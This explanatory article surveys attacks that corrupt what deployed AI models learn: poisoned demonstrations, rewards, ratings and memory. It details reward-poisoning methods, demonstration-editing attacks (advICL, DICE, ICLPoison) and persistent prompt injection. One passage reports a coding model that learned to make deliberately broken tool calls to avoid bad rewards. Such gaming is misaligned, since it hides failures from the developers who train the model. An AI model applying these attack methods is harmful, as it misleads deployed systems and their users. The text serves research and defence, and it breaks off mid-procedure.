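# Contextual learning traps: attacks on what AI models learn after deployment

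## What it means for a deployed model to learn, and how that learning is attacked

A contextual learning trap is an attack on an AI system that learns while in use. The attacker corrupts the material the system learns from, such as the worked examples in its prompt, its users' ratings or the record of its past tasks, so the system learns something wrong and acts on it. The attacker doesn't have to break into the model or give it an order. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues introduced the term in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper posted to the research archive SSRN in March 2026. The attacks predate the term, and the paper cites laboratory studies of them from 2023 onwards.

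### Learning without retraining

Most AI products now run on a foundation model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses that term for a model that one developer trains on very large amounts of data to learn general patterns, and that other developers adapt to many uses. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the same model answers questions from one day to the next.

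The context window does change from one use to the next. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, defines it as all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the system has looked up and the results of any actions it has taken. Anthropic gives an upper limit of a million tokens, each a word or a piece of one.

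A model can pick up a new task from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the prompt contains a few customer reviews, each with a label such as "positive" or "negative", followed by one without a label, the model will usually label it in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each labeled review a demonstration. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of such methods, GPT-3 was among the large language models in which researchers first showed this ability systematically.

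Some of what looks like learning in a deployed model may be copying. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and working out a rule from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the answer that fitted the rule. The difference probably matters to an attacker, because a false example should mostly affect similar questions if the model is copying, but could affect a much wider range if it is working out a rule.

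In-context learning matters more once the model can act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that take actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their policy. A policy is the rule, explicit or implicit, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes an agent's policy as π with a subscript θ, where θ = (ψ, C). Here ψ is the underlying model and C is its context, meaning its prompt and memory. Anyone who changes C therefore changes the policy, even if ψ stays the same.

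Online learning is the broader term for continued learning from new interactions while a system is in use. It can work through C, the weights, or both.

### A purchasing agent and two sellers

A hypothetical example shows how the attack works. A company has an agent that buys printer paper from two sellers, A and B. After each order, the warehouse reports whether the delivery was good or bad, and the agent reads all the reports before it places the next order. A has made 9 good deliveries out of 10 and B has made 6 out of 10, so the agent buys from A.

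Now somebody who wants B to get the business gains access to the reports and changes four of A's from good to bad. A's record drops to 5 in 10 while B's is still 6 in 10, so the agent switches to B without having been instructed to. It is following the rule its designers wanted, but applying it to a false record.

The attacker must change at least four reports. A leads by three good deliveries and each altered report closes the gap by one, so three changes only produce a tie. The attacker could also leave A alone and turn all four of B's bad reports into good ones, which gives B 10 in 10 against A's 9. An attacker who can add reports but can't edit them needs more. It takes six invented bad reports about A to push it below B (9 in 16, or about 56%), or 31 invented good reports about B to push it above A.

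The damage is easy to miss because B still delivers well 6 times in 10, but the company gets about three more bad deliveries in every ten orders than it would have had from A.

The mistake also tends to last. The usual mathematical model for this kind of choice is the contextual bandit. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on agents that adjust their choices during use, defines it as a series of rounds in which the learner sees a situation, picks one action and learns the reward for that action only. An agent that has switched to B therefore gets no new reports about A, whose record stays at 5 in 10. As long as B keeps up its usual standard, the agent has no reason to switch back.

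A few trial orders would quickly fix this. Three good deliveries in a row would bring A to 8 in 13, or 62%, enough to overtake B. But language-model agents seem to be bad at trying alternatives. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites tests on bandit problems and simple games in which such agents explored too little because they favoured actions that appeared often in the record or had produced the best results so far. An attacker may need to tamper only once to mislead such an agent, but would have to keep falsifying new reports if the agent kept testing its alternatives.

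### Where the lesson is kept

The difficulty of undoing the damage depends on where the system stores what it has learned. In the case above, the lesson exists only in the current context, because the agent rereads the raw reports each time. If someone restores the four reports, the agent goes back to A with the next order.

Suppose instead that the agent sums up its experience in a note, to the effect that A is unreliable, and loads the note at the start of every later session. Correcting the reports no longer helps, since the agent may never look at them again. Somebody has to find the note. Many agents now keep stored text of this sort. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, a blog post from the agent-software company LangChain, gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent that updates a file called SOUL.md over time. It can also go back over recent tasks in a separate job, which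 OpenClaw calls "dreaming", and extract lessons from them. (Chase files this under learning in the "context", by which he means instructions and skills that configure an agent from outside its main code. The context window is a different thing: stored text has no effect until the system loads it there.)

The lesson can also end up in the weights if the company uses the delivery reports to retrain the model. Retraining used to be rare. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, while it is in service. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with Composer and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, checks that the model hasn't got worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

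Cursor's experience also shows how flawed feedback can teach a model a bad policy without any attacker. At first the company discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a bad reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. They could see what had gone wrong, and they controlled the reward. A false lesson learned from users' reactions might be harder to trace. Engineers also can't delete a lesson from the weights as they would delete a sentence from a document, so they have to go back to an earlier version or train the lesson out.

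Inside the model, the gap between context and weights is smaller than all this suggests. Language models are built from many repeated units called transformer blocks. An earlier proof showed that, for a simple block, adding context has exactly the same effect on the computation as making a particular small change to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends this result to modern designs and tests it on two models, Gemma 3 and Falcon. With the weights changed and the context removed, each model produced the same text as it had with its original weights and the context. So a false lesson in the prompt isn't necessarily weaker than one in the weights, but in practice its effect disappears when the context is removed.

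### What the definition covers

Franklin and colleagues sort traps into six classes by what each one targets: perception, reasoning, memory and learning, action, the dynamics among several agents, and the human overseer. Contextual learning traps belong to the memory and learning class, which the paper calls "cognitive state" traps. That class also includes two kinds of poisoned storage.

One is the poisoned knowledge base. Many systems look up documents and add them to the prompt before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who plants a false statement in those documents can get the system to treat it as fact. The other is poisoned memory, in which the attacker adds an entry to the agent's own records that looks harmless and does damage only when a later task retrieves it. In the paper-buying case, a false entry in the company wiki saying that A has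 gone bankrupt would poison the knowledge base. The altered delivery reports work a little differently, because they give the agent evidence from which it concludes for itself that it should avoid A.

The paper's summary table defines a contextual learning trap as one that corrupts "few-shot demonstrations or reward signals" so that the agent's in-context learning serves the attacker's goals. (Few-shot demonstrations are a small number of examples in the prompt.) The main text also includes attacks on online reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards as it goes, and describes the whole group as exploiting foundation models' ability to learn "at inference time", meaning while the model is running. The evidence it cites comes from laboratory studies of altered examples, false rewards and manipulated preference ratings.

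The preference ratings don't quite fit the definition. They come from work on online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer repeatedly uses their judgements to update the model. These updates change the model's weights, so they are training, even if the model is in service at the time. NIST treats the split between attacks on training and attacks on a deployed model as one of the major divisions in the field, and online RLHF falls on both sides of it. It is sensible to keep the example and loosen the definition to "learning while in use", which covers both, because an attacker who files false ratings is doing much the same thing whether the ratings end up in a prompt or in a training run.

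Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. That is a fair description of contextual learning traps, though a proof of concept means only that someone made the attack work under conditions they chose.

### Comparison with static prompt attacks

The more familiar way to attack a language model is to give it text that makes it misbehave as soon as it reads it. Usually the text contains an instruction. Seller B, for example, might hide an instruction in its product page for any visiting agent to order from B. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so a model that is supposed to read a web page may follow instructions on it. This kind of attack is static, meaning that the text is fixed and the model doesn't need to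 learn anything for it to work.

| | Static prompt attack | Contextual learning trap |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Text that the model will read | Examples, rewards, ratings or records that the model learns from |
| Is there a command? | Usually | No, the model infers what to do |
| Does it reach inputs the attacker never touched? | Usually only within the task where the model reads the text | Yes, wherever the model applies the lesson |
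| How long does it last? | Normally until the text leaves the context | As long as the system keeps the lesson |
| Does it take several interactions? | Often one is enough | Often several, but one prompt full of false examples can do it |

These are tendencies, and every row has exceptions.

An attacker can change what a model learns without controlling the text it reads. A saboteur who delayed four of A's lorries would get the same result as one who edited four of A's reports, but with the delays, every report in the record would be true. Franklin and colleagues allow for something like this when they write of steering an agent through "crafted environmental interactions". A filter that looks for suspicious text would find nothing, because no text was altered.

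The lack of a command doesn't prove that a trap targets learning either. The paper has a separate class of traps that use loaded or authoritative wording to influence an agent's reasoning, and like a false delivery report, they contain no commands. A product page that keeps calling B "the industry standard" may sway the agent toward B without teaching it anything about deliveries.

An agent that has learned to distrust supplier A when buying paper may also stop buying A's toner, even though the attacker never tampered with a toner order. This depends on how the model generalises, and results from Yang and colleagues suggest that models differ in this respect. Prompt attacks can also spread. *Thread*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes an agent that serves several people in one Slack channel. One person's malicious message can affect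 how the agent later deals with the others.

The same entry warns that an instruction can stay active for the rest of a conversation, which can run over several sessions. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* also covers a longer-lasting variant, in which the attacker gets the model to add an instruction to its memory.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post from a software security non-profit, recounts a real case. Researchers at Cisco found that when a developer copied a code repository and let Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code install the repository's required packages, malicious text could enter the agent's persistent memory and global settings. From there, the text could influence the agent in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed this route by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the context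 that the model trusts most. OWASP calls the attack persistent prompt injection, which seems right because the text persisted but the agent didn't have to infer anything from examples or rewards.

Checking whether the effect disappears when the system can't learn is more useful than checking any single row of the table. If the purchasing agent has a fixed rule to buy from A whatever the reports say, the four false reports have no effect. B's hidden instruction might still work, because it doesn't depend on the reports. If the suspected lesson is in the weights, the tester freezes them at an earlier version and repeats the task. If it is in stored text, the tester stops the agent from saving or loading notes and starts a new session.

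The test is least helpful for what a model learns from its current context, because the model reads its prompt and learns from it in the same pass, so a tester can't turn off only the learning. The tester could remove the examples or past results instead, but that would also remove whatever the attacker wrote, and the effect would vanish whether or not it came from learning. It makes more sense to try new inputs and see whether the behaviour follows the false pattern.

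An attack can be both a prompt attack and an attack on learning. Franklin and colleagues say that their traps may overlap. False demonstrations are the clearest example, because they are text in a prompt and also what the model learns from. An instruction that an agent saves to memory is another mixed case. With saving switched off, the instruction would still work in the session where the agent first read it, but it would be gone in the next.

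## 2016 to 2022: false rewards for systems that train as they act

### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman and talked to people on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft told visitors to its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that by the next day Tay had over 50,000 Twitter followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets. Ingram (2016) wrote in *Fortune* that the tweets included Holocaust denial and offensive terms about a prominent game developer. Microsoft then took Tay offline.

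Microsoft first attributed the trouble to learning, saying "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". In a later apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but didn't describe the flaw. It is therefore unclear whether users taught Tay to be abusive or found a way to make it post their words.

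Oscar Schwartz's 2019 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a 4chan post that urged people to flood the chatbot Tay with abuse a few hours after its release. Users found a "repeat after me" function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. The Verge (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied this way. Those tweets didn't result from an attack on learning, because a bot with its learning switched off would also have repeated the words.

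Some of the other tweets are harder to explain, because The Verge noted that a few of the odder ones came unprompted. Schwartz also thought Tay had done more than repeat text on demand. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond explained that Microsoft had designed Tay to work users' text into its replies and tweets. He doubted that "learning" was the right word for recording, cutting up and reassembling strings of words. Even this crude reuse would be enough for an attack on learning if one user's abuse changed what Tay later told someone else. But none of these accounts links an abusive tweet to an earlier user's input, and the text Microsoft used to build Tay could have produced some of the odd ones. Although the episode is good evidence that people will try to corrupt a system that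 learns in public, it is only weak evidence that they succeeded with Tay.

Researchers have treated the attack on Tay as a success anyway. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites Tay as a bot that Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. The paper then describes a hypothetical chatbot that treats its users' moods as rewards. The chatbot compliments a user, the user pretends to be angry, and the chatbot learns not to give compliments. The reports on Tay mention no such rewards, but the example illustrates fairly well the problem that theorists had begun to study since Tay.

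### Bandits, states and regret

The purchasing agent with two paper sellers faced a bandit problem, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. Each action yields a reward that varies randomly around a fixed average unknown to the learner. Researchers score the learner by its regret, the total reward it has lost by not always taking the best action. A good bandit algorithm keeps trying the actions that look worse, in case its estimates are wrong, but does so less and less often. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

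A Markov decision process (MDP) extends the bandit problem by letting today's action affect tomorrow's choices. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a table of transition probabilities P, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. A bandit problem is an MDP with only one state. If the agent also had to manage a warehouse, the state might be the amount of paper on the shelves, and each order would change the next day's state. A policy for an MDP must specify an action for every state.

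Reward poisoning means changing the rewards a learner receives so that it learns the wrong policy. The altered delivery reports did this to the purchasing agent.

### The smallest change that makes the wrong policy best

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let M be the true environment, M̂ the false one that the attacker presents to the learner, and π† the target policy. Let ρ(π, M̂) be the score of a policy π in the false environment, which is either its average reward per step or its discounted total, suitably scaled. The attacker then has to

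minimise the cost of changing M into M̂,

subject to ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π.

The margin ε is how far ahead the target must be. The cost is a weighted sum of the changes to rewards and transition probabilities. The attacker keeps this cost small to avoid detection.

Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the rival policies that differ from the target in a single state. With two actions, this cuts the number of rivals to check from 511 to nine when there are nine states, and from about 10³⁰ to 100 when there are 100 states.

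Changing the transitions means changing what happens after an action, as the saboteur did by delaying seller A's lorries. Doing this alone doesn't always work. In a test environment with four states in a chain, no such change could put the target ahead by more than 0.75. Attacks that could change the rewards could always achieve the chosen margin, though larger margins required larger changes.

The attack described so far targets a learner that receives the whole false environment at once and plans in it. A learner that trains as it acts sees only one reward and one new state at a time, so the attacker draws each of them from M̂ instead of M. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses, as long as that algorithm would have found the best policy in the real environment. The target policy is the best one in the false environment, so the learner loses reward there whenever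 it departs from the target. An algorithm with low regret can't do this often, which makes the attack more reliable against better learners.

The attack that takes the least effort is also different when the system learns as it acts. Against a planner, the attacker saves effort by slightly improving the rewards for the target actions as well as making the alternatives worse. Against an online learner, improving those rewards adds effort, because the learner soon takes the target actions at almost every step and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore left the rewards and transitions for the target actions unchanged. This restriction also makes the attack much faster to compute. For a chain of 100 states, their program took 1.3 seconds with the restriction and 273 seconds without it.

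The experiments on online attacks covered only the four-state chain and a nine-state navigation problem. The learners mostly followed the target policy. The restricted attack required little tampering throughout, while the total tampering in the unrestricted attack grew in proportion to time.

### A two-action example

Suppose a learner has two actions with true mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, and an attacker wants the second to appear better by 0.1. The attacker leaves the second action's rewards alone, so the first must appear to have a mean reward of 0.4. This requires the attacker to subtract an average of 0.4 from the reward each time the learner takes the first action.

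The total change to the rewards depends on how often the learner tries the first action. Each try adds 0.1 to its regret in the false problem, the difference between 0.5 and 0.4. If that regret comes to 6 over 10,000 steps, the learner has tried the first action 60 times, and the attacker has changed the rewards by 60 × 0.4 = 24 in total.

Those 24 units lead the learner to take the second action 9,940 times, losing 0.3 units of real reward each time, or 2,982 in total. An attacker who instead raised the second action's reward by 0.4, to 0.9, would have to do so at almost every step, for a total change of nearly 4,000 units.

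If the reward can only be 0 or 1, like a bad or good delivery report, the attacker can't subtract 0.4 from it but can turn some successes into failures. The first action succeeds about 48 times in 60 tries, so changing half of those successes, about 24 reports, lowers its average to 0.4. The total change in reward is the same as subtracting 0.4 on each of the 60 tries.

### Why the cost grows so slowly

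Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved how the total change an attacker makes to the rewards grows as the learner keeps running. If an algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of time, so does the number of times it tries the apparently worse action. The attacker changes the reward only on those tries. If the learner in the example makes 60 of them in 10,000 steps, it would make about 90 in a million and 120 in a hundred million, and the total change would rise from 24 to 36 to 48.

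This depends on the learner exploring less over time. A learner that always picked at random in 1% of its steps would try the first action about 500,000 times in a hundred million steps, at a cost to the attacker of 200,000. Rakhsha and colleagues saw a mild form of this effect with one learner that never stopped exploring. The attacker's average cost against it levelled off instead of continuing to fall.

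The two-action example also assumes that the attacker knows the true averages. An attacker who guessed and subtracted only 0.2 from the first action's rewards would leave its average at 0.6, still above the target's 0.5, and the attack would fail. Jun and colleagues' main contribution was an attack that works without this knowledge. The attacker sees each true reward before passing it on, so it can keep its own running averages. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough to put that action's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin allows for errors in the estimates and shrinks as results for the target accumulate.

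They proved that this works against two standard algorithms. The first, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the best average reward but picks at random with probability ε (not the margin above). The second, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to the average of any action it has seldom tried. In a simulation with two actions, ε-greedy took the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, but in only 6 without the attack. UCB took the better action only twice in ten million rounds under attack. Most of the tampering came near the start, since a few large changes made the better action look so poor that UCB avoided it for a long time.

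That suggests a way to attack with less total change to the rewards. With UCB, the number of tries falls roughly with the square of the margin, so doubling the margin in the example to 0.2 would cut the 60 tries to about 15. Each try would need a change of 0.5 instead of 0.4, but the total would drop from 24 to 7.5. Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows in advance how long the learner will run can use larger margins to reduce the total change to about the square root of the logarithm of the run's length. They left open whether an attacker could do this without knowing the length. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) gave an attack that can, and proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. Such attacks have to push rewards down, so they are limited when rewards can't go below zero.

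*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) removed a different restriction with an attack that doesn't require knowing which bandit algorithm the learner uses. The total change the attacker makes to the rewards still grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Adapting to what the learner has learned so far

Even a low-effort attack may be slow when there are many states. If the attacker fixes the false rewards at the start, it has to wait for the learner to reach every state that matters and discover the rewards there. If the learner explores at random, this can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states.

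Zhang and colleagues let the attacker respond to the learner's progress. Their learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each state. The attacker could read this table at every step and change each reward by up to a fixed limit. Their attack first uses temporary rewards to lead the learner to the most distant state where the attacker wants to change its behavior. It changes which action the learner prefers there, then does the same for the next state without undoing the earlier change. If there are only a few such states, the time this takes grows polynomially with the number of states in the environment, not exponentially.

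They tried both approaches on a row of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gave 1. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it was in the leftmost state. Over 100,000 steps, the learner's table differed from the attacker's target for about 30 steps on average under the adaptive attack and 9,430 under the fixed one.

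The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the fixed one by only 0.2. In a second experiment, both attackers had a limit of 2, and the length of the row varied from 3 to 12 states. As the row got longer, the time needed grew roughly exponentially for the fixed attack but linearly for the adaptive attacks. This advantage depends on large changes to the rewards. When the limit was 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

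The same paper also shows when a learner is safe. A change of at most Δ at every step can shift a long-run value by no more than Δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times Δ with the γ of 0.9 that Zhang and colleagues used. To reverse the learner's preference between two actions, the attacker can push one value down and the other up, so the two shifts together must cover the gap between the values. If the smallest gap in any state is larger than 20Δ, the learner ends up with the right policy whatever the attacker does. In the five-state row, this made the learner safe against changes below 0.0069, a small fraction of the penalty for a single move. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee a successful attack only above 0.132, but their attacks also worked at 0.1, so the true boundary is lower. They suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin.

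### Deep reinforcement learning

Tabular methods list every state and action in a table, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Deep reinforcement learning handles such problems by replacing the table with a neural network. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) identifies only one earlier study that poisoned the rewards of such systems, by Sun and colleagues in 2020. The attacker in that study had to know how the learner updated its network and to see a whole batch of training data before choosing what to change.

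Xu and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker. It knew which states and actions were possible but not how the environment worked or which algorithm the learner used, and it lacked the computing power to study either.

One of their attacks picks an arbitrary policy and penalises the learner whenever it follows that policy. In a maze, this rules out one direction at every junction, and at some junction that direction is likely to be the only way out. If the maze has few walls, the learner can take another route, so a second attack penalises every action except those of a randomly chosen policy. The learner ends up copying the random policy, which will probably never find the exit. In both attacks, the attacker seldom has to intervene, for the reason that Jun and colleagues gave: the learner soon stops taking the actions that bring a penalty.

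The tests covered six learning algorithms and eight standard control problems, including balancing a pole and making simulated bodies walk. Depending on the test, the attacker could change rewards in 0.5% to 20% of training steps. Both attacks usually made the learner much worse, even though Xu and colleagues scored each run by the best policy the learner had found at any point. Exceptions included one algorithm on a moon-landing task. Changing rewards at random moments usually did little harm, so the damage came from choosing which actions to penalise.

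The attacker's lack of knowledge had drawbacks, however. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks can't teach a chosen target policy. For example, the attacks can make a walking robot fall over but can't make it walk to a particular place. The individual changes to rewards were also large, exceeding the range of average rewards that a learner could earn in one step.

### What the attacker has to know and control

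| Study | What the attacker knows or sees | What it can change | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | The type of algorithm, each action and each true reward, but not the averages | Rewards, by any amount | One chosen action in almost every round |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | The true rewards and transitions, but not the algorithm | Rewards and transitions | A complete target policy |
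| Zhang and colleagues | The environment, the algorithm and the learner's current table | Rewards, up to a limit per step | Chosen actions in chosen states |
| Xu and colleagues | The possible states and actions, and each step as it happens | Rewards, in a limited share of steps | Poor performance |

All four attackers can intercept a reward between the environment and the learner and change it. Jun and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that large commercial systems choose actions, collect rewards and update the policy in separate places. Someone who broke into the connection between two of those places could alter the rewards. The assumption fits an insider or an intruder better than it fits the people who pestered Tay, who could send their own messages but couldn't alter anyone else's.

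A user who can only add feedback has a harder job. In the two-action example, if every reward is a rating between 0 and 1 and the attacker controls a fixed share of the ratings for the first action, rating it 0 every time lowers its average below 0.5 only if that share is above 37.5%. An attacker who also rates the second action 1 every time needs just over 23% of the ratings for each action. But the attacker has to keep rating the second action, or its average will drift back towards 0.5 and the learner may switch back, so the logarithmic limit on the attacker's effort no longer applies.

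Later researchers applied the target policy, the false rewards and the use of regret as a measure of damage to language models, including models that read their rewards in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. The guarantees are harder to carry over because most of the proofs rely on a learner that would reliably find the best action if the rewards were honest, and a language model can be deployed without proof that it would. The attacker would need far less than 24 units against a model that gave up on the first action after two or three bad results, while changing the rewards would have no effect on a model that ignored them.

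## 2023 to 2025: altered examples in the prompt

A language model can learn from the examples in its prompt without receiving any rewards, so an attacker can also mislead it by changing those examples. Five groups of researchers tested such attacks in papers from 2023 to 2025. In all five, the attacker left the answers in the examples correct and changed the texts or the wording around them. The effect is easier to understand in a cruder attack that labels the examples with wrong answers.

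### How a false demonstration changes other answers

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that most documents stick to one kind of content. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that learns to predict the next word therefore has to work out what kind of document it is reading, which Xie and colleagues call the concept. A prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" is an odd document, but the model can still infer the concept the two lines share and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

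In symbols, with a sum in place of the paper's integral:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

This is Bayesian inference. The model starts with some concepts more likely than others and updates those probabilities based on the demonstrations. The attacker targets the last factor, p(concept | prompt), which the demonstrations largely determine. The model applies it to whatever question comes next, including questions the attacker never saw.

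Suppose a prompt asks for the sentiment of film reviews, and only two concepts are possible. Either "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings or somebody has reversed them. Before the model reads any demonstrations, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the usual meanings. The attacker then adds glowing reviews labelled "negative". Each one is nine times as likely under the reversed meanings, so it multiplies the odds of a reversal by nine.

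| Reversed demonstrations | Odds, reversed to usual | Probability of reversed meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

If the model always gives the more probable answer, the first two reversed demonstrations have no visible effect, but the third makes it mislabel almost every clear-cut review. Each correct demonstration cancels one reversed one, so a prompt with five correct demonstrations would need eight reversed ones to reach 88%.

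The theory behind this has narrow support. Xie and colleagues proved that a model's answers approach the best accuracy the task allows as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training data exactly, that those data come from a simple type of random process, and that the right concept is among those in the data and distinct enough from the others. It also assumes an honest prompt, in which all the demonstrations share one concept. Their experiments used small artificial datasets. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) later set out a Bayesian account for large models in practical use.

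The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes rival explanations of in-context learning as still in contention. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) discusses the Bayesian account alongside research showing that suitably built transformers can run a version of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train models. If models learn from prompts this way, a false demonstration would act like a false training example and could still affect answers to other questions, so an attacker might not care which explanation is right.

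The odds in the example are invented, and real models vary in how easily they give up the usual meaning of a word. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier tests found that models the size of GPT-3 can eventually adopt reversed labels but smaller ones can't. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a different result on tasks that require understanding the text in the prompt, such as spotting hate speech. All the models in that study learned the reversed labels, including one with only about 1.2 billion parameters (weights). The different tasks may explain the different results. If the first finding is right, a more capable model could be easier to mislead with consistently false labels, because it is better at learning from the prompt.

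Xie and colleagues also found that longer examples reduce errors, because the model gets information about the task from the texts as well as from the labels. An attack could therefore work by changing only the texts.

### Small changes that cause mistakes

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes advICL, a program that makes small edits to the demonstrations but not to the question. The program ranks the words in the demonstrations by how much they affect the answer. For each word, it tries inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or replacing the whole word, and keeps the edit that most reduces the probability of the correct answer. A similarity limit keeps each demonstration close to the original. The attacker needs the model's scores for the possible answers, but not its weights.

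In one case, LLaMA-7B classified an article about a footballer as "Athlete" with 89% probability. After a few edits to the examples in the prompt, such as changing "River" to "Rievr" in an article about a Romanian river, it labeled the footballer article "Artist" with 48% probability.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B on four classification datasets. They defined the attack success rate as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. With eight demonstrations, the rate for LLaMA-7B reached 97.7% on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia articles on 14 topics, and 56.4% on SST-2, a set of film reviews. With a single demonstration, which gives the attacker less text to edit, the DBpedia rate was 59.4%.

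These numbers are a poor measure of how much the model had mislearned, because the program fitted its edits to one question at a time. When Wang and colleagues reused the same edited demonstrations with other questions, accuracy on DBpedia fell only from 79% to 53%. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose slightly. So they wrote a second version of the program to find edits that work on 15 sample questions at once, and tested the result on new questions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy with eight demonstrations then fell from 79% to 22% on DBpedia and from 94% to 55% on SST-2, but only from 64% to 58% on RTE. These results are better evidence of an attack on learning, because accuracy fell on questions that the attacker hadn't seen.

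The same gap appears in programming tasks. In *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024) renamed local variables in code demonstrations, which doesn't change what the code does. Their program, DICE, uses a language model to generate plausible new names and tries them one by one until the target model's answer changes. Given five demonstrations, the coding model StarChat correctly judged whether a function contained a security flaw 60% of the time before the attack and 15% after it. DICE needed about 114 queries to StarChat for each success. When CodeLlama translated code from Java to C# with seven altered demonstrations, its average score for similarity to a correct translation fell by 62%.

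Querying a commercial model that often would be expensive, so Ge and colleagues prepared the demonstrations on CodeLlama, using a random set of questions, and reused them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two models' scores for summarising code fell by 3% to 13% in seven of eight tests and by 24% in the eighth.

### ICLPoison and the model's hidden states

An attacker who edits a shared dataset may know neither the questions nor the model. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, designed an attack called ICLPoison for this case. (He and colleagues published the work at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025.)

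A language model processes its prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Earlier research had found that the last token's hidden state encodes something like a summary of the task. He and colleagues first added random noise to the hidden states in Llama2-7B. Accuracy fell more when they added noise to every layer than when they added it only to the layer that best captured the task, so they concluded that the attack should shift the hidden states in all layers at once.

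They scored an edit that turns a text x into x′ by

D(x, x′) = the minimum, over all layers l, of ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖.

Here h_l is the hidden state of the last token in layer l, and the double bars mean a vector's length. Dividing each hidden state by its length makes the layers comparable. Because D is the smallest shift in any layer, an edit that leaves even one layer unchanged scores badly.

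The search for a high score goes as follows:

1. The program places one demonstration before a stand-in question and records the hidden states in an open model.
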